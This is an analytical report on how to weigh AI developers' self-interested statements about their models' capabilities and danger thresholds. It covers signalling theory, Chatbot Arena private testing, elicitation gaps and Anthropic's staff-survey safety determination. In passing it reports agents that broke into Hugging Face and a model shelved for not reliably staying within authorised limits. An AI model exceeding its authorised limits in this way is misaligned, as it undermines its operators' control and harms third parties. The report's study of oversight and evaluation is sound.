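Often forecasters have only the word of a source with a stake in the answer, and nobody can repeat its analysis. People who hold the fourth view would still use the source's statement. They ask how likely the source was to make it if the facts were one way, and how likely if they were the other. The statement is worthless if the source would have made it in either case, but it is evidence if the two probabilities differ, however strong the source's motive.

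### A developer's ruling on its own model

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI model is over a danger threshold. The developer knows whether it is, and would save money on safeguards if the regulator believed the model was below. The developer always says "below" when that is true. When the model is over, the developer admits it half the time and says "below" the other half.

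Out of 1,000 such models, 700 are below the threshold and 300 are over it. The regulator hears "below" about all of the 700 and about 150 of the 300. After hearing "below", she should therefore put the chance that the model is over the threshold at 150 in 850, or 18%. In the usual notation,

P(over, given "below") = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.18

If she hears "above", she can be certain, because the developer says it only when it is true.

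Subtracting a bias would be difficult here because the ruling contains no figure. Ignoring the developer would leave the regulator at 30% every time, even though she could have been certain in 15% of cases. The best argument for the fourth view is that listening can't make her worse informed on average if she knows how the developer behaves. Even if the developer always said "below", she would still be at 30%.

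Suppose the developer also gains from seeming advanced, perhaps because investors take a dangerous model to be a capable one, and so says "above" one time in five when the model is below the threshold. The regulator then hears 140 false claims of "above" along with the 150 true ones, so a model reported as "above" has only a 52% chance of being above the threshold. For a model reported as "below", that chance rises only slightly, from 18% to 21%.

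A statement against interest is a report that puts its source at a disadvantage, which makes it harder to explain by motive. It is strong evidence only if the regulator knows which answer would benefit the source, and even a small doubt about that weakens it.

| How often the developer says "above" when the model is below | Chance that the model is over, after "above" | Chance that the model is over, after "below" |
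|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 18% |
| 1 time in 100 | 96% | 18% |
| 1 time in 20 | 81% | 18% |
| 1 time in 5 | 52% | 21% |
| 1 time in 2 | 30% | 30% |

The regulator could estimate these rates from past rulings that somebody later checked. If there are no such rulings for a new kind of danger, as may happen, she has to guess the rates from what she thinks the developer wants. People who disagree about the developer's motives will then interpret the same admission differently, as they do with real admissions by AI developers.

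She also has to know whether several statements have one cause. Suppose three teams inside the developer all say "below". If each team would have hidden a dangerous result half the time, independently of the others, the chance that the model is over falls to 5%. If management decides what all three say, their statements count as one and the chance is still 18%.

### Why only rough statements are believable

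So far this report has treated the developer's habits as fixed. A real developer would choose its words with the regulator's reaction in mind. Economists call its statements cheap talk if the developer gives up nothing by making them and nobody can check them. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are. They all say they are good, so the firm learns nothing.

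*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that talk can still be informative if the two sides want partly the same thing. Suppose a model's danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and only the developer knows the level. The developer wants safeguards that match the danger. The regulator wants them 10 points higher, but both agree that more dangerous models need more safeguards.

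The regulator can't rely on exact figures. If she believed them, a developer with a danger level of 60 would report 50, and she would add her 10 points and set the safeguards at 60, the level the developer wanted. If she corrected for this, the developer would just understate the danger by more.

Suppose instead that the developer says only "low", for anything up to 70, or "high", for anything above. The regulator adds her 10 points to the middle of each range, so she sets safeguards of 45 for "low" and 95 for "high". A developer at 60 prefers 45, which is 15 points from what it wants, while 95 is 35 points away. A developer at 80 prefers 95, which is closer than 45. At exactly 70, both are 25 points away. No developer gains by lying, because the only available lie would change the safeguards by 50 points, which is too much even for a developer that wants them somewhat lower than the regulator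 does.

Lecture slides from Columbia University derive the general rule for this case. If the regulator wants safeguards a points higher than the developer does, and m₁, m₂ and so on are the boundaries between the ranges, then

mᵢ₊₁ = 2mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁ − 4a

Each range is therefore narrower than the one below it by 4a. The two ranges described earlier fit when a is 10, and four fit when a is 2.5: 0 to 40, 40 to 70, 70 to 90 and 90 to 100. Once a reaches 25, the regulator can't believe anything the developer says.

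Sobel and Crawford proved that the source in effect always reports only the range in which the truth lies, and that it can convey more when its interests are closer to the listener's. (Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in their proof in a *Corrigendum*, but the theorem on ranges was right.) The economist whose clients could believe only "above" or "below" the consensus was in a similar position.

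An aggregator who gets a danger score of 34 from an interested source should therefore probably treat it as "low" and ignore the exact number. She should also expect an assurance to be vaguer than an admission. Neither is a lie, but when a is 10, "low" covers 70 points of the scale and "high" covers only 30.

The theory gives only an upper limit on what the regulator can learn. The same model always has another stable outcome, in which she ignores whatever the developer says and the developer, knowing this, says anything it likes.

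### Doubt about what the source wants

In the example with the 30% chance, a developer that cared only about the cost of safeguards would never say "above". One explanation for the admissions is that half of all developers want the regulator to know the truth, while the other half always say "below". All the figures stay the same under this explanation, but they now show that the regulator's suspicion hurts honest developers whose models are below the threshold. The regulator fully believes an honest developer that says "above", but when one truthfully says "below", she still thinks there is an 18% chance that its model is over.

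In *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, Morgan and Stocken (2003) found a similar asymmetry when they modeled analysts whose motives investors don't know. Any doubt about those motives prevents the analyst from conveying everything he knows. Under certain conditions, an analyst who wants to inform investors can credibly give them bad news but never good news. Broad categories like the ratings that brokers use also arise in the model without anybody imposing them.

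An honest developer can lower the 18% only by doing something a dishonest one would avoid, such as letting outsiders test the model, so here the fourth view has to be supplemented with the third.

Admissions can also be strategic. If admitting a minor danger does a developer little harm, and readers then trust its denial of a major one, the two statements together serve its interests. The regulator should ask how much the whole announcement harmed the developer, and how likely a developer with something to hide would have been to make it.

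### Silence

A source may be unable to lie but free to say nothing, for instance when auditors would check any test result it published. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of this case to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom.

In a later article, *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a furnace salesman whose chart shows a low lifetime cost for one model. The salesman chose what to put on the chart, so a careful buyer will wonder about the figures he left out.

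Suppose developers can either publish an audited danger score between 0 and 100 or withhold it, and every score is equally likely. If nobody published, the regulator would assume a score of 50 for everyone, so developers with scores below 50 would do better to publish. Silence would then mean a score between 50 and 100, or 75 on average, so developers between 50 and 75 would publish too. This continues until only the worst stay silent. The regulator learns nearly everything without a law requiring disclosure, by assuming the worst about those who don't publish.

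The argument fails if silence has an innocent explanation. In the earlier example, the model has a 30% chance of being over the threshold. Suppose a decisive test exists and the developer publishes the result only if it is "below". If the regulator knows that the developer ran the test, she can conclude from silence that the model is over. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer ran it, silence raises the chance that the model is over to 68%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance, silence raises it to only 46%.

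A developer with a bad result gains if people think it may never have run the test. A developer that fears a bad result may gain by not running it. If publishing is expensive or would reveal trade secrets, the developer also has an excuse for silence. The regulator can remove some of these excuses by naming the tests in advance and requiring developers to say whether they ran each one.

She also has to notice that something is missing. That is easy for a furnace buyer who knows every furnace has a fuel bill, but harder for someone reading about a new technology who doesn't know which tests are possible.

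### Choosing advisers by their bias

The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a decision maker may rationally prefer a biased adviser to a neutral one. The threshold example shows how. The original developer makes a false statement about 150 of every 1,000 models, but it never says "above" falsely, so all 150 are missed dangers. A neutral tester who is right 85% of the time, whether the model is above or below the threshold, also makes 150 mistakes, of which 45 are missed dangers and 105 are false alarms.

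Suppose the regulator is reluctant to interfere and will restrict a model only if she is at least 80% sure that it is over the threshold. The tester's "above" leaves her only 71% sure, so she would never act on it. The developer's "above" makes her certain. The developer's report is more useful to her, although the developer is no more accurate and has an obvious motive to mislead her.

A cautious regulator, who will allow a release only if the chance of danger is below 10%, should consult the tester instead. If the tester says "below", her estimate falls to 7%, but if the developer says it, her estimate is still 18%. She could also use a campaign group that wants the model stopped and often raises false alarms, because she could believe it when it said "below". In each case the useful adviser is biased towards what the regulator would have done anyway, because an answer that goes against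 that bias can change her mind.

She can also ask both. Suppose the campaign group knows the truth too, and it says "above" every time the model is over the threshold and half the time when the model is below.

| Developer | Campaign group | Share of all cases | Chance that the model is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Above" | "Above" | 15% | 100% |
| "Below" | "Below" | 35% | 0% |
| "Below" | "Above" | 50% | 30% |

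If the two agree, the regulator knows the answer. If they disagree, her estimate returns to 30%, as though she had asked neither. This result depends on the campaigners knowing what the developer knows. A group that had no access to the model and always said "above" would add no information.

In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan allowed for advisers who plan what to say. Two experts who both know the truth speak one after the other. If both lean in the same direction, the decision maker does no better by consulting both than by consulting only the better of the two. If they lean in opposite directions, hearing both always helps, and a debate with a chance to reply can reveal the whole truth.

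People in a laboratory did less well than such models allow. In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Vespa and Wilson tested a setting with several advisers and a question with more than one dimension, where in theory the advisers could reveal the whole truth. They did so only in particular versions of the experiment, and usually revealed just part of it. The advisers exaggerated much as the theory predicted, but the people they advised used various rules of thumb to interpret what they said.

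More advisers can even leave the decision maker worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that this can happen when disclosing verifiable evidence is expensive. A developer with a favourable test result expects any further information to move the regulator towards the truth anyway. If it thinks others will supply some, it has less reason to pay for publication, and each source may rely on the others to disclose. The effect reverses when the expense lies in hiding or falsifying evidence. A developer with a bad result expects other sources to undo some of the benefit of hiding it, so their presence makes the developer more willing to reveal it.

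### Analysts who speak in two tongues

Reading a statement in the light of the source's motive works best when the source knows the truth and chooses what to say about it. It works less well when the source is sincerely optimistic, so an aggregator would like to know which kind of source she has.

Securities analysts allow a test of this view because they publish both a recommendation to buy, hold or sell a company's shares and a forecast of its earnings. An analyst is affiliated if his bank has handled the company's share issues. Small investors seem to take recommendations at face value. In trading records from the New York Stock Exchange, they bought after "buy" and did nothing after "hold". Large investors did nothing after "buy" and sold after "hold", as if "buy" meant "hold" and "hold" meant "sell".

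Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, reasoned that a sincere optimist should be optimistic in both recommendations and earnings forecasts. Suppose that most analysts say "hold" and expect earnings of $2.00 a share. An affiliated analyst who says "buy" and forecasts $2.10 may just like the company. That explanation fits less well if he says "strong buy" but forecasts $1.95. He may want small investors to buy the shares while giving the company's managers a forecast they can easily beat.

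They found that this strategic pattern was common and was related to measures of how far analysts' incentives conflicted with investors'. The link to incentives matters because an honest analyst may also expect low earnings and still recommend a share that is cheap enough. But that would not obviously explain why the pattern is related to conflicts of interest.

The earnings forecast may not be the analyst's true belief either. Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who issue a relatively high recommendation and a relatively low earnings forecast for the same company on the same day forecast its earnings less accurately. These analysts may therefore be shading both statements, in opposite directions. Li and Xing also found that analysts who had issued such pairs in the previous year were more likely to stay at their firm or avoid demotion, so the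 lost accuracy seems not to have hurt their careers.

Other evidence suggests that banking business has less influence. Patrick Bajari and John Krainer studied recommendations for companies in the NASDAQ 100 index between 1998 and 2003, and in most versions of their model an investment-banking deal had no statistically significant relation to the recommendation. Industry norms and public information about the company mattered most. But if those norms were too favourable, comparing analysts with and without a deal would miss the bias they all shared.

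Hefei Wang found a difference between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts only in the "Strong Buy" category. Recommendations from analysts whose banks had underwritten the shares also did worse, relative to others, when uncertainty about the company was greater. An investor who discounted every affiliated recommendation equally would therefore correct the "Strong Buys" too little and some of the others too much.

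The same kind of check is possible wherever a source reveals its view of one thing in two ways. Plosser and Santos judged whether banks believed their own risk estimates by looking at the interest rates they charged. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, compared analysts' public recommendations with the information they pass privately to fund managers. But a match between two statements doesn't prove sincerity, because an analyst who deliberately inflates both his recommendation and his earnings forecast will look like an honest optimist. The test therefore probably misses some strategic analysts.

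## Which way AI developers' motives push

An analyst can bias judgments in two directions at once by recommending a company's shares to small investors while giving its managers a low earnings forecast to beat. AI developers also describe the same product to different readers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described the new model to customers as a major step up from Opus 5, and reported that one tester had used it to finish a software migration in less than a day that would have taken a team of engineers weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which contained the company's safety rulings on the model and was published the same day, put its AI research abilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model, and called it far from a substitute for the company's own researchers.

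Both descriptions may be accurate, since they compare the model with different predecessors and on different kinds of work. But each also serves the company's interests, because customers pay for ability and a finding of too much ability would have obliged the company to do more about safety. Critics therefore accuse AI developers both of overstating and of understating what their models can do, and an aggregator has to know which way to adjust a developer's report before adjusting it.

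### Reasons to overstate and reasons to understate

Investors pay more for a company whose models are improving quickly. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Customers want the best model, and many researchers want to work where the best models are.

Developers that want governments to regulate AI have another reason to make progress look fast, because it strengthens their case. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a slower pace of development. President Trump dismissed the fears behind the call as "a hoax" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). A week earlier OpenAI had described how much AI was speeding up its own research, while its chief scientist called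 for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The programmer Willison (2026) remarked that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI", a reference to artificial general intelligence, the industry's older name for its goal.

Developers' reasons to understate a model's danger come mostly from safety policies. If a developer rules that a model has reached a danger level, it may have to add safeguards, delay the release or limit who can use the model. The ruling may also give lawmakers a reason to act. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies should honour their thresholds even when a case doesn't seem to count, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions. Brundage,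 Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". They point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad finding.

### Private tests before a public ranking

The clearest evidence of overstatement comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that shows people anonymous answers from two AI models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into Elo-like scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few favoured companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon gained most in the period the paper covered.

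In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On an Elo scale, a lead of that size raises the chance of winning from 50% to 64%. The researchers also entered their own private versions in the real ranking and found that a company can gain from entering several versions even if they are identical or nearly identical.

When the versions are identical, the gain is pure luck. Suppose the votes measure each version's score with a typical error of 10 points. The highest-scoring of ten equally good versions will then score about 15 points too high on average, even though every vote is real.

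Defenders of the ranking can reasonably reply that a company that builds ten versions and releases the best one does have a better product. If the versions' true quality also varies by a typical 10 points, the best score will be about 22 points above the average version, and 11 of those points will be real. A reader could subtract the other 11, which are luck, only if the ranking published how many versions each company had tried and how much they differed.

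### A target that OpenAI set and graded

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The previous autumn, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the deadline for building one. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result.

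Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use AI. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. For each human working day, AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this second figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs all day and fails adds as much to the figure as one that succeeds.

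The success rates are better evidence. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and success generally increased between January and July. But a human had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are shorter than the few days mentioned in the definition. The definition also includes human direction, so the interventions don't contradict the claim, but they show how much the result depends on the wording, which OpenAI chose.

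OpenAI published these weaknesses itself. It called its measurements preliminary, warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with them, and noted that its computing power had also grown. A company that only wanted to impress investors would probably have left out the interventions. Any overstatement is therefore in the headline, and a careful reader can correct some of it from the details.

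### Weak tests and missing reasons

A developer that would prefer a low result can rest by putting little effort into elicitation.

Anthropic tested two of its models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and reported 0.21 for the older model and 0.24 for the newer one. METR had already measured 0.51 for the older model, so the gap between testers was ten times the gap between models. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model was not in fact dangerous, but Meta's tests had not ruled out that it was.

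The number of attempts also affects the score. A model that solves a task 15% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. If users can recognise a correct answer, the second figure is closer to how useful the model is to them. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, and later reported about 0.72 after allowing for several attempts.

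These cases don't prove that the companies wanted low scores, since good elicitation takes time and skilled staff, and Google DeepMind published the higher figure itself. Still, a company has less reason to look for mistakes in a test that lets it release a product than in one that makes the product look bad. An outsider could check for a motive by comparing the effort a developer puts into safety tests with the effort it puts into the benchmarks it advertises.

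Some developers have also published strong test results and then judged the model safe, without explaining how the results supported that judgment. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 equalled or beat human experts on three of four published biology tests. OpenAI still placed the model below its danger level and didn't state what score would have changed that decision. Google DeepMind supported its judgment of Gemini 2.5 Pro's chemical and biological risks with six multiple-choice tests and no comparison with people. These judgments may have been right. An outsider could often have reached the same conclusion from the abilities of earlier models, in which case the published tests added little.

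Anthropic gave clearer reasons in September 2026. It judged that Opus 5.5 could not help make novel chemical or biological weapons because the model still had several weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1. For AI research, it named a quantity readers can try to check, a doubling of the pace of development.

However, the tests had become less useful. Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026, was below its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. In his analysis of the model, *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz complains that models now reach the top of all the company's tests of autonomous work, so the ruling has to rest on judgement. He accepts the main argument for it, which was that Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos 5, and Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold.

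Repeated comparisons of this kind can add up to a large error. Suppose the danger level is 100 and the company clears a model at 90. If it then clears every new model that is no more than 3 points above the last, the fourth new model can be at 102, even though no single decision would look unreasonable.

### Two statements about Claude in one week

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, compared with less than 1% in February. Five days later, it reported in the Opus 5.5 system card that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. A reader of both might suspect the company of exaggerating in one.

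The 26% comes from a new measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 items, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then analyzed how people did each task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

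The rating scale came from Epoch AI, an outside research organisation. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which Epoch calls its best first attempt, rates over sixty tasks from 0 to 5 for automation. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI works alone. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5.

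A large share of automated work doesn't have to double the pace. Suppose the shares measure working time. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else stayed the same, the remaining 74% would still have to be done, so the work would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Claude also helps with the rest. If it makes the work it leads five times as fast, makes another 64% one and a half times as fast and leaves 10% unchanged, the total time falls to

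0.26/5 + 0.64/1.5 + 0.10 = 0.58

of what it was, which makes the work 1.7 times as fast. Progress may speed up by less than that, since experiments also need computing power.

Both statements could therefore be true in September, but they serve different purposes. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reported that Anthropic presented the index as a way to narrow the gap between what AI companies know and what the public knows, and urged its rivals to publish the same figures. It did so five days after Amodei had called for a slowdown, when a high figure helped his argument and may also have appealed to future shareholders. In the system card, Anthropic had to decide whether its safety policy required more of it, and a high figure there would have been inconvenient.

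In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR thought that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but considered this figure very uncertain (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

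If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. The ends of the interval give 1.4 and 2.4. Anthropic's September statement is only just compatible with these numbers, and only because of its two qualifications. Without the words "AI-attributable", the best estimate would have been close to a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

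The September and November figures differ partly because they covered different models. The system card for Haiku 5.5, a later model in the same family as Opus 5.5, gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic had finished training one of them in July and another in August or September. A developer that reports only on released models can therefore describe each one accurately and still give the public an outdated picture of its progress.

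METR's figure may also be too high. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on other tasks. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. Anthropic's conduct is also evidence against simple concealment. It published the 26% before the system card and invited METR in, and one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report on where the company stood when measured against its safety policy.

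Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell which way the index itself is biased. A Claude model may overrate Claude's work, or it may miss help from Claude that staff never wrote down. Having people rate a few hundred of the same tasks would give some idea of the direction.

### Admissions that cost something

If developers mostly understated danger, we would expect them to announce it rarely. OpenAI did so on 1 September 2026, when it named GPT-6 Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model at the Critical cyber level, the highest level in its safety policy. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get access to the full cyber abilities.

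OpenAI has published unusually good data on what a developer loses by making such an admission. On 7 August, when it had only preliminary evidence about Astra, it restricted work on the model to more secure systems. In the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, fell by a further 59.2% for Astra-class models. Other models got 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers lost some use of their best model but kept nearly all their computing power. The data don't cover lost sales.

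The announcement may also have attracted customers. A bank or government looking for security holes in its own software has reason to want the model that finds the most. A developer could therefore gain from calling its model dangerous. As in the earlier example of the regulator, even occasional false claims would make the admission less convincing.

Such false claims would be risky, though, because testers would soon notice that the model couldn't do what OpenAI had announced, and the restrictions would apply even if the claim were false. The admission is therefore good evidence that Astra is very capable at cyber attacks. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would have been as frank about a danger that had no appeal to customers.

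OpenAI's next decision is harder to explain as advertising. In late September it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a company that holds back a product loses the sales whether or not anyone believes its reasons.

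Even so, shelving the model may have been in OpenAI's interest. Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and another incident with a newly released model could have brought lawsuits and stricter rules. The decision shows that OpenAI thought the problem serious enough to outweigh the lost sales, but the company might not have given up the same sales in a year without an incident.

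Smaller admissions can be more informative if they have no sales value. Along with its index, Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in one week of July. The true share may be somewhat higher because, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. A company that presents itself as careful gains little from publishing such a low number and could easily have left it out.

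### One correction or several

Suppose a developer overstates its models' ability by 10 points to customers and understates it by 10 points in its safety rulings. If it makes equal numbers of both kinds of statement, its average bias is zero, so correcting every statement by that average would change nothing. An aggregator needs to correct each kind separately.

| Statement | What the developer may gain | Likely direction of bias |
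|---|---|---|
| Product launch or benchmark score | Sales, investment, recruits | Too high |
| Ruling that a model is below a danger level | Fewer safeguards, earlier release | Ability too low |
| Ruling that a model is above a danger level | A reputation for power or for care | Usually small; too high if the danger helps sell the model |
| Milestone or measure of research automation | Investment and influence on policy, against pressure for safeguards | Unclear |

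Separate corrections need separate track records, and hardly any exist. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, found that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on the patchy information companies choose to release. Benchmark scores are easier to check because anyone can retest a released model. An outsider who repeated a developer's tests on 20 models could estimate how much the developer usually overstates its scores. The same method would not work for threshold determinations, because nobody has 20 that later events have settled.

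For the last row of the table, an aggregator may not know whether bias pushes the developer's figure up or down. Employees' estimates don't settle the question. The survey on Opus 4.6 may have encouraged low answers, but in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence. The aggregator should leave the figure unchanged but give it less weight. If a developer's error apart from bias is typically 10 points, and its bias is equally likely to be 20 points up or down, the variance rises from 100 to 500, so the figure should get a fifth of the weight it would get without the bias.

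The direction in which a developer's motives push can also change with its situation. A high figure for research automation became more useful to Anthropic once Amodei was arguing for a slowdown. The same figure would be less welcome if it meant the company had to stop work on one of its own models.

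## A staff survey used as a safety determination

METR later saw the survey questions behind Anthropic's February 2026 safety determination for Claude Opus 4.6, so outsiders can follow how sixteen employees' initial answers became the published result.

### Why Anthropic asked its staff

The danger threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had built automated tests to rule out this ability. A model that failed them could hardly replace a researcher, but passing them proved little because most covered short, well-defined tasks.

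Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. In one, which involved speeding up the training of a small language model, Anthropic set the pass mark at four times the original speed, and Opus 4.6 reached 34 times. On a set of scaled-down problems from the company's own research, a score below 0.60 would have ruled out the danger level, and the model scored 0.61. It failed to write a good enough compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, passing 66% of the harder checks when it needed 90%.

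Anthropic decided that the tests no longer gave useful evidence and relied on a staff survey instead. Its previous surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models. This time it included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, because it thought heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate. But it admitted that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well.

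The choice of respondents alone can change the result. The sixteen estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. These figures were lower than in the earlier surveys, probably because Anthropic had asked different people. One question was less exposed to this problem because it asked staff to compare the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 with the previous improvement, and someone who overrates every model by the same amount will still get that comparison right. Nobody thought the latest improvement was larger.

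Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would put the model over the threshold, but it expected a model at that level to get many, from most or all of its research areas.

### From five dissenters to none

On the main question, eleven of the sixteen staff said the model was unlikely to replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work in steps and use tools). Three said it was likely to after those improvements, and two said it could already do the job.

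Anthropic then contacted those five directly. Several had given inconsistent answers, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card, which Anthropic publishes with each model, gave the result as 0 of 16.

Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. METR would have reported that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

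Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also described the survey result in less detail than the system card, which gave the original split of eleven, three and two. The report used the survey to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said only that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It left out the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements. Someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough may still think that large ones would, and the system card mentions that some respondents thought so. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points in the report.

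### What re-asking only the dissenters does

Suppose that a share a of the people who said yes will change to no if somebody asks them again, and that a share b of those who said no would change to yes. With five yeses and eleven noes at the start, the expected number of yeses is

after re-asking everyone: 5(1 − a) + 11b

after re-asking only the yeses: 5(1 − a)

Re-asking only the dissenters, who had answered yes, can lower the number of yeses but never raise it. If 60% of the 5 yeses and 20% of the 11 noes would switch when asked again, re-asking everyone would leave 4.2 yeses on average, nearly as many as before, while re-asking only the dissenters would leave 2. Because there were more than twice as many noes as yeses, even a small share of noes switching would have made a difference. Re-asking only the dissenters can lower the count even if nobody pressures them.

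Anthropic's follow-up may still have made the count more accurate. Suppose that only two of the sixteen would say yes after careful thought, and that everybody has a one in four chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. The expected number of yeses at first is then

2 × 0.75 + 14 × 0.25 = 5

which is what Anthropic got. If the follow-up corrects every misreading among those five, 1.5 yeses remain on average, much closer to the true figure of two. When an opinion is rare, most of the people who seem to hold it may have made a mistake, so checking them first is sensible. If eight of the sixteen held the opinion, the first count would be right on average, at eight, and the same follow-up would lower it to six.

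A final count of zero is also informative. Under the same assumptions, if three people really thought the answer was yes, all three would have to misread the question to avoid the follow-up, which would happen one time in 64. The method therefore works fairly well if misreadings are equally common in both directions and the follow-up does nothing except correct them.

Following up works badly if people change their answers to suit the person asking. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to imply a low risk in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. The numbers don't rule out moderate pressure. If all five employees had believed their first answers and each had a 50% chance of changing their answer under pressure, at least four would have done so about 19% of the time.

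If, as Anthropic explained, nearly a third of the respondents misunderstood the question or hadn't thought it through, some of the other eleven, who read the same words, may have had a higher threshold in mind than Anthropic intended. Re-asking everyone, or a random few from each side, would have shown whether they did. Anthropic could also have followed up with people whose own answers were inconsistent, whichever way they had answered the main question.

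### What "unlikely" leaves open

The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have been 0 of 16 whether all sixteen employees had put the chance at 2% or at 45%. Surveying 1,600 people or taking a median would not have helped, because the form did not collect the probabilities that an aggregator needs. Someone who wants to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely has to know whether the staff meant 2% or 45%.

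Colleagues who know the same test results may also share an error, so the sixteen noes count for less than sixteen independent ones.

The sample was also small. If the sixteen had been a random sample of a large staff, a count of zero would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to 17% of the staff thinking the model was close enough. The original five yeses would be compatible with anything from 11% to 59%. These figures are shares of employees who hold an opinion, not the probability that the opinion is right.

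METR's concern about the wording applies more to some parts of the survey than others. The title and opening line both named the danger level, but the opening line was at least neutral about the result, since it described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level "out or in". The label above the main question is harder to defend because it described the abilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see" within three months.

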